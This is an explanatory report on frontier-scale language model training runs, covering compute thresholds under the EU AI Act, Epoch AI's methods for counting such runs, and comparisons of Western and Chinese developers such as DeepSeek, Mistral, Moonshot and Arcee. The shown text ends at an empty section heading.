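# Which companies train very large language models, and how to judge whether a large training run yields a capable system

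## What a very large training run is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The developer feeds the program an enormous collection of text, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the real text, without anyone writing the rules by hand. The whole process, from blank program to finished model, is called a training run. The largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and are usually measured against GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023.

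By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, had identified 33 models at roughly GPT-4's scale or above, from twelve developers in four countries. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2026, belongs near this group. It is a good example because DeepSeek disclosed more about it than most American companies now disclose about their models.

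### The basic terms

Models read and write text in tokens, such as short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. DeepSeek's models use a vocabulary of about 128,000 different tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4 Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text and the smaller V4 Flash on 32 trillion. The text includes web pages, computer code, mathematics, and long documents such as scientific papers. V4 Pro processed it in batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, and the training procedure slightly adjusted the model's internal numbers after each batch. At that batch size, 33 trillion tokens make about 350,000 rounds of adjustment.

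Those internal numbers are the parameters. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but it uses only 49 billion of them, about 3 per cent, to process any one token. These are its active parameters. The two counts differ because V4 Pro has a "mixture of experts" design. Each token passes through 61 layers in turn, and each layer contains 384 separate sub-networks, the experts, plus one more that every token uses. A routing step picks six of the 384 for each token, and the rest are not used for that token. In an older, "dense" design, every parameter works on every token, so the total and active counts are equal.

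Training has two stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole text collection. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes how it behaves and reasons. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each specialist was trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on tasks where a scoring system rewarded good results (reinforcement learning). Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' predictions. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and it also matters when the outputs come from a competitor's stronger model.

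Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, in a training run. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The EU's AI Act, as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes it, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Large runs use around 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A machine performing 10^15 operations per second would need more than 300 years to do that many. Ten thousand such machines, working together with no loss of speed, would need under twelve days. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed. Developers also quote FLOP for using a finished model. For example, DeepSeek's figure of 27 per cent of the FLOP of the predecessor model V3.2 refers to producing one token with a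 very long input, not to training.

DeepSeek described the run in a technical report, a developer's own account of how it built a model and how the model scored, usually without review by outside scientists. The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. V4 Pro is also an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published the trained parameters online, in this case under a permissive licence, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and repeat the tests. According to The Decoder, it was the largest open-weight model by total parameters at its release, ahead of two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 (1.1 trillion) and GLM-5.1 (754 billion).

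### Four things that people call size

"Largest" in that last sentence refers to total parameters. A headline about a giant model may instead refer to how much training data or compute it used, or how much it cost, and the choice of measure can change which model is bigger. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that the American company Meta released in 2024, is a useful comparison for the two DeepSeek models.

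| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | about 1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | about 16 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | about 0.25 × 10^25 FLOP |

DeepSeek reported the parameter and token counts for the V4 models. Their compute figures are rough calculations, based on six operations per active parameter per token, and cover only pretraining. The compute figure for Llama is Epoch AI's estimate, and Llama's token count is inferred from that estimate.

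V4 Pro has four times as many total parameters as Llama, but Llama took almost four times as much training compute because it used all 405 billion of its parameters on every token. The two DeepSeek models were trained on nearly the same amount of data, and Llama was trained on the least. Total parameters are the least informative of these measures for judging how much effort went into a run, though announcements tend to lead with them.

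Money is harder to pin down, because "cost" can mean at least three different sums. One is the price of the computing for a single run. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimated that 10^23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at the cloud prices of December 2023. A run a hundred times larger would then cost tens of millions. That fits a remark by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, that its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that training this model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. However, dollar figures give only a rough idea of the number of operations. From a similar remark about the next version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI could only place the run between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range. Chips also deliver more operations per dollar every year, so a later run can use more FLOP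 and still be cheaper.

Another sum is the purchase price of the hardware. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses "investment" to mean the price of a computing cluster's chips, servers and cables, which its owner can use for many runs. The remaining sum is everything a company spends on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Such spending also covers experiments and answering customers, so it doesn't show the price of one model.

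### The thresholds and what they are for

Of the four measures, regulators and trackers have settled on training compute because a developer can forecast it before a run starts, it is a single number, and it tends to correlate with benchmark performance. Two compute thresholds are in common use.

The lower threshold is 10^23 FLOP. Rahman and colleagues chose it in April 2024 to define "large-scale" models, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still describes it as a static threshold. The European Commission uses the same number in its guidelines on "general-purpose AI models", whose providers take on additional duties. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally belongs to this category if it is above 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The number is only an indication, so the category may exclude a narrow model above the threshold or include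 a versatile one below it.

The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is set in the AI Act itself. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk, text as of 27 July 2026), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than that amount. The model is then classed as having "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties. In this report, a frontier-scale run means one of about 10^25 FLOP or more, unless the text gives another threshold.

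EU legislators used compute as a proxy for capability, not as a measure of danger in itself. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, which explains the rule, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do, and defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission can also place a model in the class by individual decision, whatever its compute. The count adds up the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, which could decide whether V4 Pro crosses the threshold. On the rough figure above, pretraining alone took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and further work equal to 3 or 4 per cent of that would carry the model over, though the uncertainty in the estimate is far larger than the gap.

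Neither threshold has changed, and more models cross each one every year. DeepMind, then a British laboratory of Google's parent company, built the first two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, both of which played the board game Go. Developers released more than 40 such models in 2023. By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had counted 81 confirmed models and another 86 possible ones. The Stack reported that Epoch AI's count had reached at least 201, with 126 more possible, when the Commission presented its guidelines in mid-2025.

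In any year, a few training runs use nearly as much compute as the largest one, and many more use far less. Epoch AI found that this pattern had held fairly steadily since 2010, while the compute of the largest run grew about 4.6 times a year. At that rate, a fixed threshold set at the compute of one year's largest run equals about a fifth of the largest run a year later and about a hundredth after three years. More runs therefore exceed the threshold over time. Cheaper chips also help smaller developers reach it, and the total number of models keeps growing.

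Epoch AI has projected how many models will exceed a still higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that the first to do so was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. If past trends continue, there would be about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 projection is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. The true totals will be higher, because these figures cover only models notable enough for Epoch AI's database and count a pretrained model and its post-trained descendants as one.

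Keeping the compute threshold current is already a practical problem for the EU. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. He also reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. A run of 10^25 FLOP put a developer among the leaders in 2023. In 2026, it is evidence that the developer has substantial funding and skilled engineers, but only weak evidence that it is close to the leaders.

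### What an outsider may conclude

When a developer announces a very large training run, forecasters want to know what outsiders can conclude about the model, for two reasons. The first is to estimate how many serious competitors there are, because a capability that only three companies can build spreads differently from one that thirty can build, and three companies can reach an agreement more easily. The second is to estimate how far the others are behind the leaders, since that gap determines how long only a few companies have a new capability.

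Size alone is a poor guide to which companies to count as competitors and to how capable their models are. Epoch AI counts a model as near the frontier if its training took more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. It estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Pretraining for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a year later, took about 2 per cent of that, so a forecaster who counts competitors by compute would leave DeepSeek out. Yet DeepSeek, judging by reasoning benchmarks, places V4 Pro only three to six months behind the leading models. DeepSeek may get much more capability out of each operation than xAI did, or V4 Pro may have learned from the outputs of stronger models. The benchmarks may also overstate its ability, or the rough compute figure may leave out a good deal of post-training. These explanations have different implications for the next competitor, and the announcement does not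 give enough information to tell which of them holds.

Smaller models can also beat larger ones from the same developer. In DeepSeek's own table for base models, V4 Flash outscored V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks, with 13 billion active parameters to V3.2's 37 billion.

To judge a training run, an outsider first establishes who trained the model and whether the run was really new, then estimates its compute and how capable a model that much compute usually produces. The outsider next checks the technical report for gaps and contradictions, and then looks at the developer's benchmark scores, which depend heavily on how the developer ran the tests. Results from independent testers carry the most weight, and the conclusion is provisional until they exist.

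## Finding the developers that train at this scale, and who they are outside China

Most developers have no general duty to announce a training run, and those that announce one often don't disclose the compute. Epoch AI therefore searched for models and estimated their compute to reach its count of 33 models from twelve developers. An outsider can follow the same steps when a new model appears.

### How Epoch AI searched

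Few organisations can get the thousands of chips that a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs, so Epoch AI began with the companies known to have enough. It checked all the recent releases of seven of them: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It looked more briefly at the other organisations in its database.

To find developers it might have missed, Epoch AI then searched leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by benchmark score. It set a threshold at the lowest score among three models that it already placed at or above 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and Inflection-2 from the American start-up Inflection. It investigated any model that reached this threshold. The benchmarks included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. For Chinese developers,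 Epoch AI used two Chinese leaderboards and a lower threshold, set by the scores of models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP.

It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open-weight models publish them.

Epoch AI then estimated training compute. If a developer had disclosed the number of parameters and the amount of training data, or the chips and the training time, Epoch AI calculated compute from those. Otherwise it worked backwards from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That method fails for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which score higher partly because they use extra compute while answering, so Epoch AI gave those models no figure. It also fails for video generators, which have no shared benchmarks. Epoch AI compared these with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute was slightly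 under 10^25 FLOP, and presumed that a clearly better video model from a company with more chips had exceeded 10^25.

Epoch AI placed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the newest dating from about May 2025. It thought another 22 were probably below that threshold but could not rule them out. For some, the margin of error crossed the threshold. For others, the developer had disclosed too little for any estimate, but its resources and leaderboard position made a run of that size plausible.

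Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and it gives no number for eight of the speculative ones. Three of the 33 models are video generators (OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3), which leaves 30 that work mainly with language. Six estimates lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a small downward correction would take those models off the list.

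### What the search can miss

A search for high scores finds successful runs. If a developer used 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre model, the search would miss it, and Epoch AI would learn of it only if the developer was one of the seven it reviewed closely or had announced the details. The list therefore probably understates how many organisations have trained at this scale and overstates how well such runs usually turn out.

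Rahman and colleagues, who ran Epoch AI's earlier and wider search for models above 10^23 FLOP, pointed out that laboratories may keep large models secret and that nobody knows how many they have kept. Epoch AI expects the largest models of any period to become known eventually, with a delay between training and release, so the leading companies' largest models mostly stay hidden for only a matter of months. It is harder to identify the model behind a commercial product. Rahman and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbots on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, or Salesforce's EinsteinGPT, ran on the company's own large model or on one from OpenAI.

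Searching in local languages reduces the language barrier to finding these developers. Rahman and colleagues searched in 15 languages besides English, including Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Japanese and Russian. For three to six keywords in each language, they read the first 100 results on the most popular local search engine. Chinese was among the most productive languages, and Baidu searches for phrases such as "trillion parameter" turned up many models they had not heard of. They then automated the process, covering five languages a month and aiming to find any model within three months of its release. The method still depends on press coverage and machine-translated keywords, so it could miss a model that a company described only to its customers.

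Epoch AI counts a pretrained model and its post-trained descendants as one, so DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has no entry separate from V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. This rule is sensible for finding out who can carry out a very large pretraining run, but it leaves out a company that puts a great deal of its own compute into post-training someone else's open-weight model.

The count also goes out of date quickly. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. For a current count, an outsider has to check the database itself. Epoch AI searches automatically for new models every week and says that it usually adds major ones within two weeks of release. It labels each record by how far the estimate could be off: a factor of 3 for "Confident"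 records, 10 for "Likely" and 30 for "Speculative". The true value behind a "Likely" estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be well below the threshold.

### Whether any government publishes a list

A register kept by a regulator would make most of this searching unnecessary, and EU law requires one. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, so the deadline may fall before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

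No such list appears to have been published by early October 2026. The European Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) does not mention one, though it describes the Commission's new complaint channels, its panel of 60 experts and a list of signatories to a code on labelling AI-generated content. The 10^25 threshold may also change, since the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page describes it as under review.

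The nearest substitute is the list of companies that have signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The list is a poor guide to who trains at this scale, because companies sign the code to show that they comply with the law, and much of it applies to far smaller models. Meta, which had trained Llama 3.1 405B well above the threshold, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

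Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information that the Commission's AI Office sent to developers on 29 August 2026. One set concerned safety and security, and the Commission did not name the recipients. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. That number gives an idea of how many developers the EU rules reach, but those rules apply from about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the scale considered here.

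American state laws don't fill the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires large developers to publish their own safety documents but doesn't set up a public register of models. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 2027.

### The developers

Four American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, account for 21 of Epoch AI's 33 models, and Chinese developers for four. The remaining eight come from five developers: Mistral, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection and Aramco. The table covers those five, plus four other companies that often come up in discussions of large models. Compute figures are Epoch AI's except for Arcee's, which is a rough calculation from the company's own numbers.

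| Developer | Country | Largest run with public details | How the figure is known | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | United States | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Training time, hardware and company statements | Closed (Grok-2 is open-weight) |
| Mistral | France | Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP; no figure for Large 4 | Details of an earlier model and the chips, plus benchmark scores | Open-weight |
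| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Parameters and training data | Open-weight |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | Metabrain, 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Parameters and training data, low precision | Closed |
| Inflection | United States | Inflection-2, 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Stated by the company | Closed |
| Arcee | United States | Trinity Large, about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Active parameters and tokens | Open-weight |
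| Microsoft | United States | MAI-1-preview, no figure | Only the number of chips is public | Closed |
| Amazon | United States | Nova models, no figure | Neither parameters nor tokens are public | Closed |
| Cohere | Canada | Command A, no figure | Parameters are public, tokens are not | Open-weight, non-commercial |
| For comparison: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | United States | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25; Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26; Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25; Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and data for Meta; mostly inference from benchmarks or related models for the others | Closed, except Meta's Llama releases |

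The comparison row understates the four largest developers. Epoch AI has no number for several of their later models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it listed Llama 4 Behemoth while Meta was still training the model.

xAI is the clear outlier among the other developers. Its Grok-3 run used about 15 times as much compute as Grok-2, and about three times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI could make a high-precision estimate because Elon Musk and xAI had talked publicly about the chips and the length of the run. How much capability xAI got for that compute is a separate matter. The company has kept releasing models since and had reached Grok 4.7 by October 2026.

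Nvidia makes most of the chips that the others train on, so access to hardware never constrained it. Its Nemotron-4 340B is a dense model with 340 billion parameters. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute corresponds to about 9 trillion tokens. That is little more than half the data Arcee used for Trinity Large, but Nvidia's run took about 14 times as much compute because the model is dense.

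The least expected entry is Metabrain, which Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, announced in 2024 as a model for its own operations, with 250 billion parameters and 7 trillion "data points". If a data point is a token and the model is dense, six operations per parameter per token give about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, in line with Epoch AI's figure. If either assumption is wrong, the run could fall well below the threshold. Saudi Arabia is one of the four countries on the list only because of that announcement, and outsiders can't download the model to check its size.

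Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere are missing from Epoch AI's 33 models, but the absence is stronger evidence for some of them than for others. Epoch AI reviewed every release from seven developers, including Microsoft, so Microsoft's absence is fairly good evidence that it had announced no run of this size by mid-2025. It has since released MAI-1-preview, which it says it trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performed 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in under four weeks, so Microsoft probably belongs on a current list. Epoch AI did not name Amazon among the seven, and Amazon does not publish the size of its Nova models. An outsider can infer almost nothing from the missing figure, because Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses. Cohere published Command A, a dense 111-billion-parameter model, in 2025. The model would have crossed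 the threshold with about 15 trillion training tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, but Cohere has not said how many it used.

### Mistral from Large to Large 4

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the only European developer on Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI estimated that training Mistral Large, the company's first large model, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the run's approximate cost and the prices of Scaleway, a company that rents out chips. Its estimate for Large 2 is nearly twice that, based on a mixture of evidence that it rates as low-precision.

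Mistral's next two models are mixtures of experts. The Decoder reported that Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters and that Mistral trained it on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* confirms the chip generation, but the published details don't include the number of training tokens. With 41 billion active parameters, pretraining would take about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. At the speed assumed above, 3,000 chips would need about four months to reach that total. Large 3 may therefore have taken less compute than Large 2, though it is much larger in total size.

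Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives 1.05 trillion total parameters, of which 49 to 52 billion are active. According to Gerke's *Large 4*, Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, a newer and faster generation. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations per second, the cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month. To reach that total, the model would need to train on 32 to 34 trillion tokens, almost exactly the amount used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both calculations put Large 4 near the threshold and probably above it, but confirming this would require the token count or the length of the run.

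Those figures are also for a model that Mistral had not finished. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported that training was continuing during the preview and that Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October. By November, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026), users could download and modify the model, but they needed a commercial licence to sell access to it. IO+ also reported that Mistral had trained it entirely in its own European data centres. Owning the data centres makes it more likely that Mistral can do another run, because a developer can lose access to rented chips.

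Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Mistral Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China, but at least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, Tom's Hardware reported. The compute Mistral uses per training run seems to have changed little since Large 2 in 2024, whereas xAI increased its compute per run fifteenfold between two consecutive models.

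### Arcee and other runs below the threshold

Companies with far less money than Mistral now announce models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Arcee, an American start-up, published Trinity Large in 2026 with 400 billion total parameters, nearly the same number as Llama 3.1 405B. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) states that the model uses 13 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 17 trillion tokens. That works out at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold and a twenty-ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for Llama. Arcee would have needed about 128 trillion tokens to reach the threshold with the same design.

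Arcee also divided the work with two other companies. Prime Intellect managed the cluster of 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, and DatologyAI assembled the data. Over 8 trillion tokens of DatologyAI's material were synthetic, mostly existing web pages that a model had rewritten in other formats and styles. Sirovatka and colleagues write that limited time and compute shaped the design. They report that early runs were unstable because of how the model distributed tokens among its experts, and that the chips were so new that some failed intermittently, a problem that updated firmware reduced. A small company can evidently buy much of what a large run requires, but the skill of keeping such a run stable is scarcer, and Arcee now has some experience of it.

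Many national projects also fall below the threshold. In the Gulf, the best-documented training run outside Aramco is Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Rahman and colleagues estimated that it used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. That made it the largest downloadable model by compute when they published in April 2024.

Elsewhere, the best-known models announced up to early 2026 also fall short, at least by the same rough calculation:

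- **Switzerland:** two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, worked with the national supercomputing centre to train Apertus, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That makes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the closest of this group.
- **South Korea:** SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion total parameters. With 33 billion active and about 10 trillion tokens, it comes to 2 × 10^24 FLOP.
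- **Japan:** PLaMo-100B, from the company Preferred Networks, is dense and saw 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.
- **Russia:** the bank Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra has 702 billion total and 36 billion active parameters. It would need 46 trillion tokens to cross the line.
- **India:** Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model uses about 10 billion parameters per token, so it would need about 160 trillion tokens.

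The Russian and Indian cases are inferred from size alone, and this calculation leaves out post-training. Governments support several of these projects, and successors could be much larger. The Swiss team could pass the compute threshold with less than twice the compute it used before. These entries therefore need checking again whenever one of the developers announces a new model.

### Developers that reach the scale and then stop

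A developer that has trained one model above 10^25 FLOP stays on Epoch AI's list, which can be misleading, as Inflection's case shows. The company was founded in 2022 and offered a chatbot called Pi. In November 2023 it announced Inflection-2 and stated that the training run had used 10^25 FLOP. Inflection-2 is the only one of the 33 models for which Epoch AI took the figure directly from the developer's announcement.

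In March 2024 Inflection released Inflection-2.5 and said that it had used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Epoch AI nevertheless assumed 10^25, reasoning that Inflection-2.5 beat Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks and so must have used at least as much compute. But developers often improve a model through better data and methods without using more compute, so Inflection-2.5 may not belong on the list.

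Later that month Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the staff, to build a consumer AI division. The hires came within four months of Inflection announcing that it had trained at GPT-4's scale, which it had done within two years of its founding. According to press reports, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for the right to use its models. Inflection continued selling AI systems to businesses, and its new chief executive said later in 2024 that it would no longer try to compete to build the next generation of models.

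The people who knew how to train large models kept working, however. Suleyman's division at Microsoft produced MAI-1-preview in 2025. A forecaster who listed Inflection but not Microsoft would get the total right but name the wrong company, and would miss that people with the same skills now had the backing of a far richer company.

Lack of money is the most likely reason for other developers to follow Inflection and stop training at this scale. The largest runs are growing so fast that a start-up that reaches the leading group has to raise much more money to stay there. An outsider counting current competitors should therefore check whether each developer has trained a new model of comparable size in the past year or so. Inflection fails that test, and so does Aramco unless it has trained a successor to Metabrain. Mistral passes if Large 4 turns out to be above the threshold.

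## Chinese developers of very large models

Chinese developers trained four of the 33 models that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025. Their models have since become much larger, at least by total parameter count. In the second half of 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax each released a model with more than 2 trillion total parameters, over twice as many as Mistral Large 4. Most Chinese developers also publish the number of active parameters, and some publish the number of training tokens. Together, these two numbers are enough to roughly estimate pretraining compute.

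The parameter and token counts in the table are the developers' own figures. An asterisk marks the one figure that a developer left out of its launch announcement. The column "Tokens for 10^25 FLOP" is an outside calculation of how much text a model of that design would have to process for pretraining alone to reach the threshold, again at six operations per active parameter per token. Some developers have published little lately, so the table lists an older model of theirs whose size is public, and they may have trained larger ones since.

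| Developer | Model | Total / active parameters | Tokens disclosed | Tokens for 10^25 FLOP | Weights | Training chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 33 trillion | 34 trillion | Open | Unclear |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion* | Not given at launch | 16 trillion | Open | Unclear |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 (November 2026) | About 750 billion / not given (GLM-5: 40 billion) | Not given (GLM-5: 28.5 trillion) | 42 trillion at GLM-5's active count | Promised | Unclear |
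| MiniMax | M4 (late 2026) | 2.74 trillion / 66 billion | Not given | 25 trillion | Unclear | Unclear |
| StepFun | Step-3 (July 2025) | 321 billion / 38 billion | Over 20 trillion | 44 trillion | Open | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | 2.4 trillion / 71 billion | Not given | 23 trillion | Closed | Unclear |
| ByteDance | Doubao models | Not given | Not given | Unknown | Closed | Unclear |
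| Tencent | Hunyuan-Large (November 2024) | 389 billion / 52 billion | 7 trillion | 32 trillion | Open | Unclear |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 (November 2025) | 2.4 trillion / not given | Not given | Unknown | Closed | Unclear |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5-Pro (April 2026) | 1 trillion / 42 billion | Unclear | 40 trillion | Open | Unclear |
| Ant | Ling-1T (October 2025) | 1 trillion / 50 billion | Over 20 trillion | 33 trillion | Open | Unclear |
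| Meituan | LongCat-Flash (2025) | 560 billion / 27 billion | Over 20 trillion | 62 trillion | Open | Unclear |
| China Telecom | Xing4.1-Preview (2026) | 285 billion / 17 billion | Not given | 98 trillion | Open | 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C |
| iFlytek | Spark-X2.6 (October 2026) | 293 billion / 30 billion | Not given | 56 trillion | Open | Chinese, type not given |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra (April 2025) | 135 billion, dense | 13.2 trillion | 12 trillion | Closed | 8,192 Huawei Ascend |

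Among the models with a disclosed token count, only Pangu Ultra used more than 10^25 FLOP in pretraining, and it did so narrowly. V4 Pro fell slightly short, and the rest used between about 2 and 7 × 10^24. The table has no token count for K3, Qwen4-Max or M4, but each would pass 10^25 FLOP with less text than DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, so all three probably passed it.

### The start-ups

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, has released several models since V4 Pro, all of them updates of the smaller Flash model. *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*, in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve one of these, V4.1-Flash-1017, from 17 October 2026. An update like that doesn't need a new pretraining run, so counting every DeepSeek release as a large run would overestimate how often the company trains at scale.

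Moonshot, a Beijing company, makes the Kimi models. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 1 trillion total parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. For K2.5, released in January 2026, Moonshot continued K2's pretraining with roughly 15 trillion more tokens, bringing the total compute to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

K3 was a much larger step, to 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports this total and says that the model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, but it gives neither the active parameters nor the token count. The usual figure for active parameters, 104 billion, is plausible. The 16 experts would hold at most about 50 billion of these, so the parts that every token uses would have to supply at least 54 billion. V4 Pro has similar proportions, since six of its 384 experts would account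 for about 25 billion of its 49 billion active parameters.

K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so training it on 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Moonshot used for K2, would have reached the threshold. Training it on 33 trillion tokens, as many as V4 Pro used, would have taken 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Moonshot also claims, based on its own measurements, that K3 gets about 2.5 times more out of its compute than K2 did.

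The newest Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, came out in October 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", and Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Under Epoch AI's counting rule, K3 and K3.1 Pro are one model. That rule works less well as developers move more of their compute into post-training. For example, 72news.ru's *Китайская MiniMax выпустила ИИ-модель M4 на 2,74 трлн параметров* (2026) reported that MiniMax plans to raise reinforcement learning to half of its compute.

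Z.ai, which changed its name from Zhipu in 2025, announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) reported that Z.ai built the model on the earlier GLM-5 and made it run 28 of its layers twice for each token. Z.ai calls this design a Loop Transformer. It adds processing steps without adding parameters, which makes the usual calculation harder to apply. Z.ai claims that the model matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

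The parameters in the repeated layers are used twice, so six operations per active parameter per token is too low for GLM-5.4. It is also unclear how much new pretraining Z.ai did. GLM-5 had 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If Z.ai started from those weights, the total for GLM-5.4 includes that compute plus any later training.

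StepFun, based in Shanghai, has the smallest model of the five start-ups in the table. Pretraining for its Step-3 model comes to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

### The internet companies

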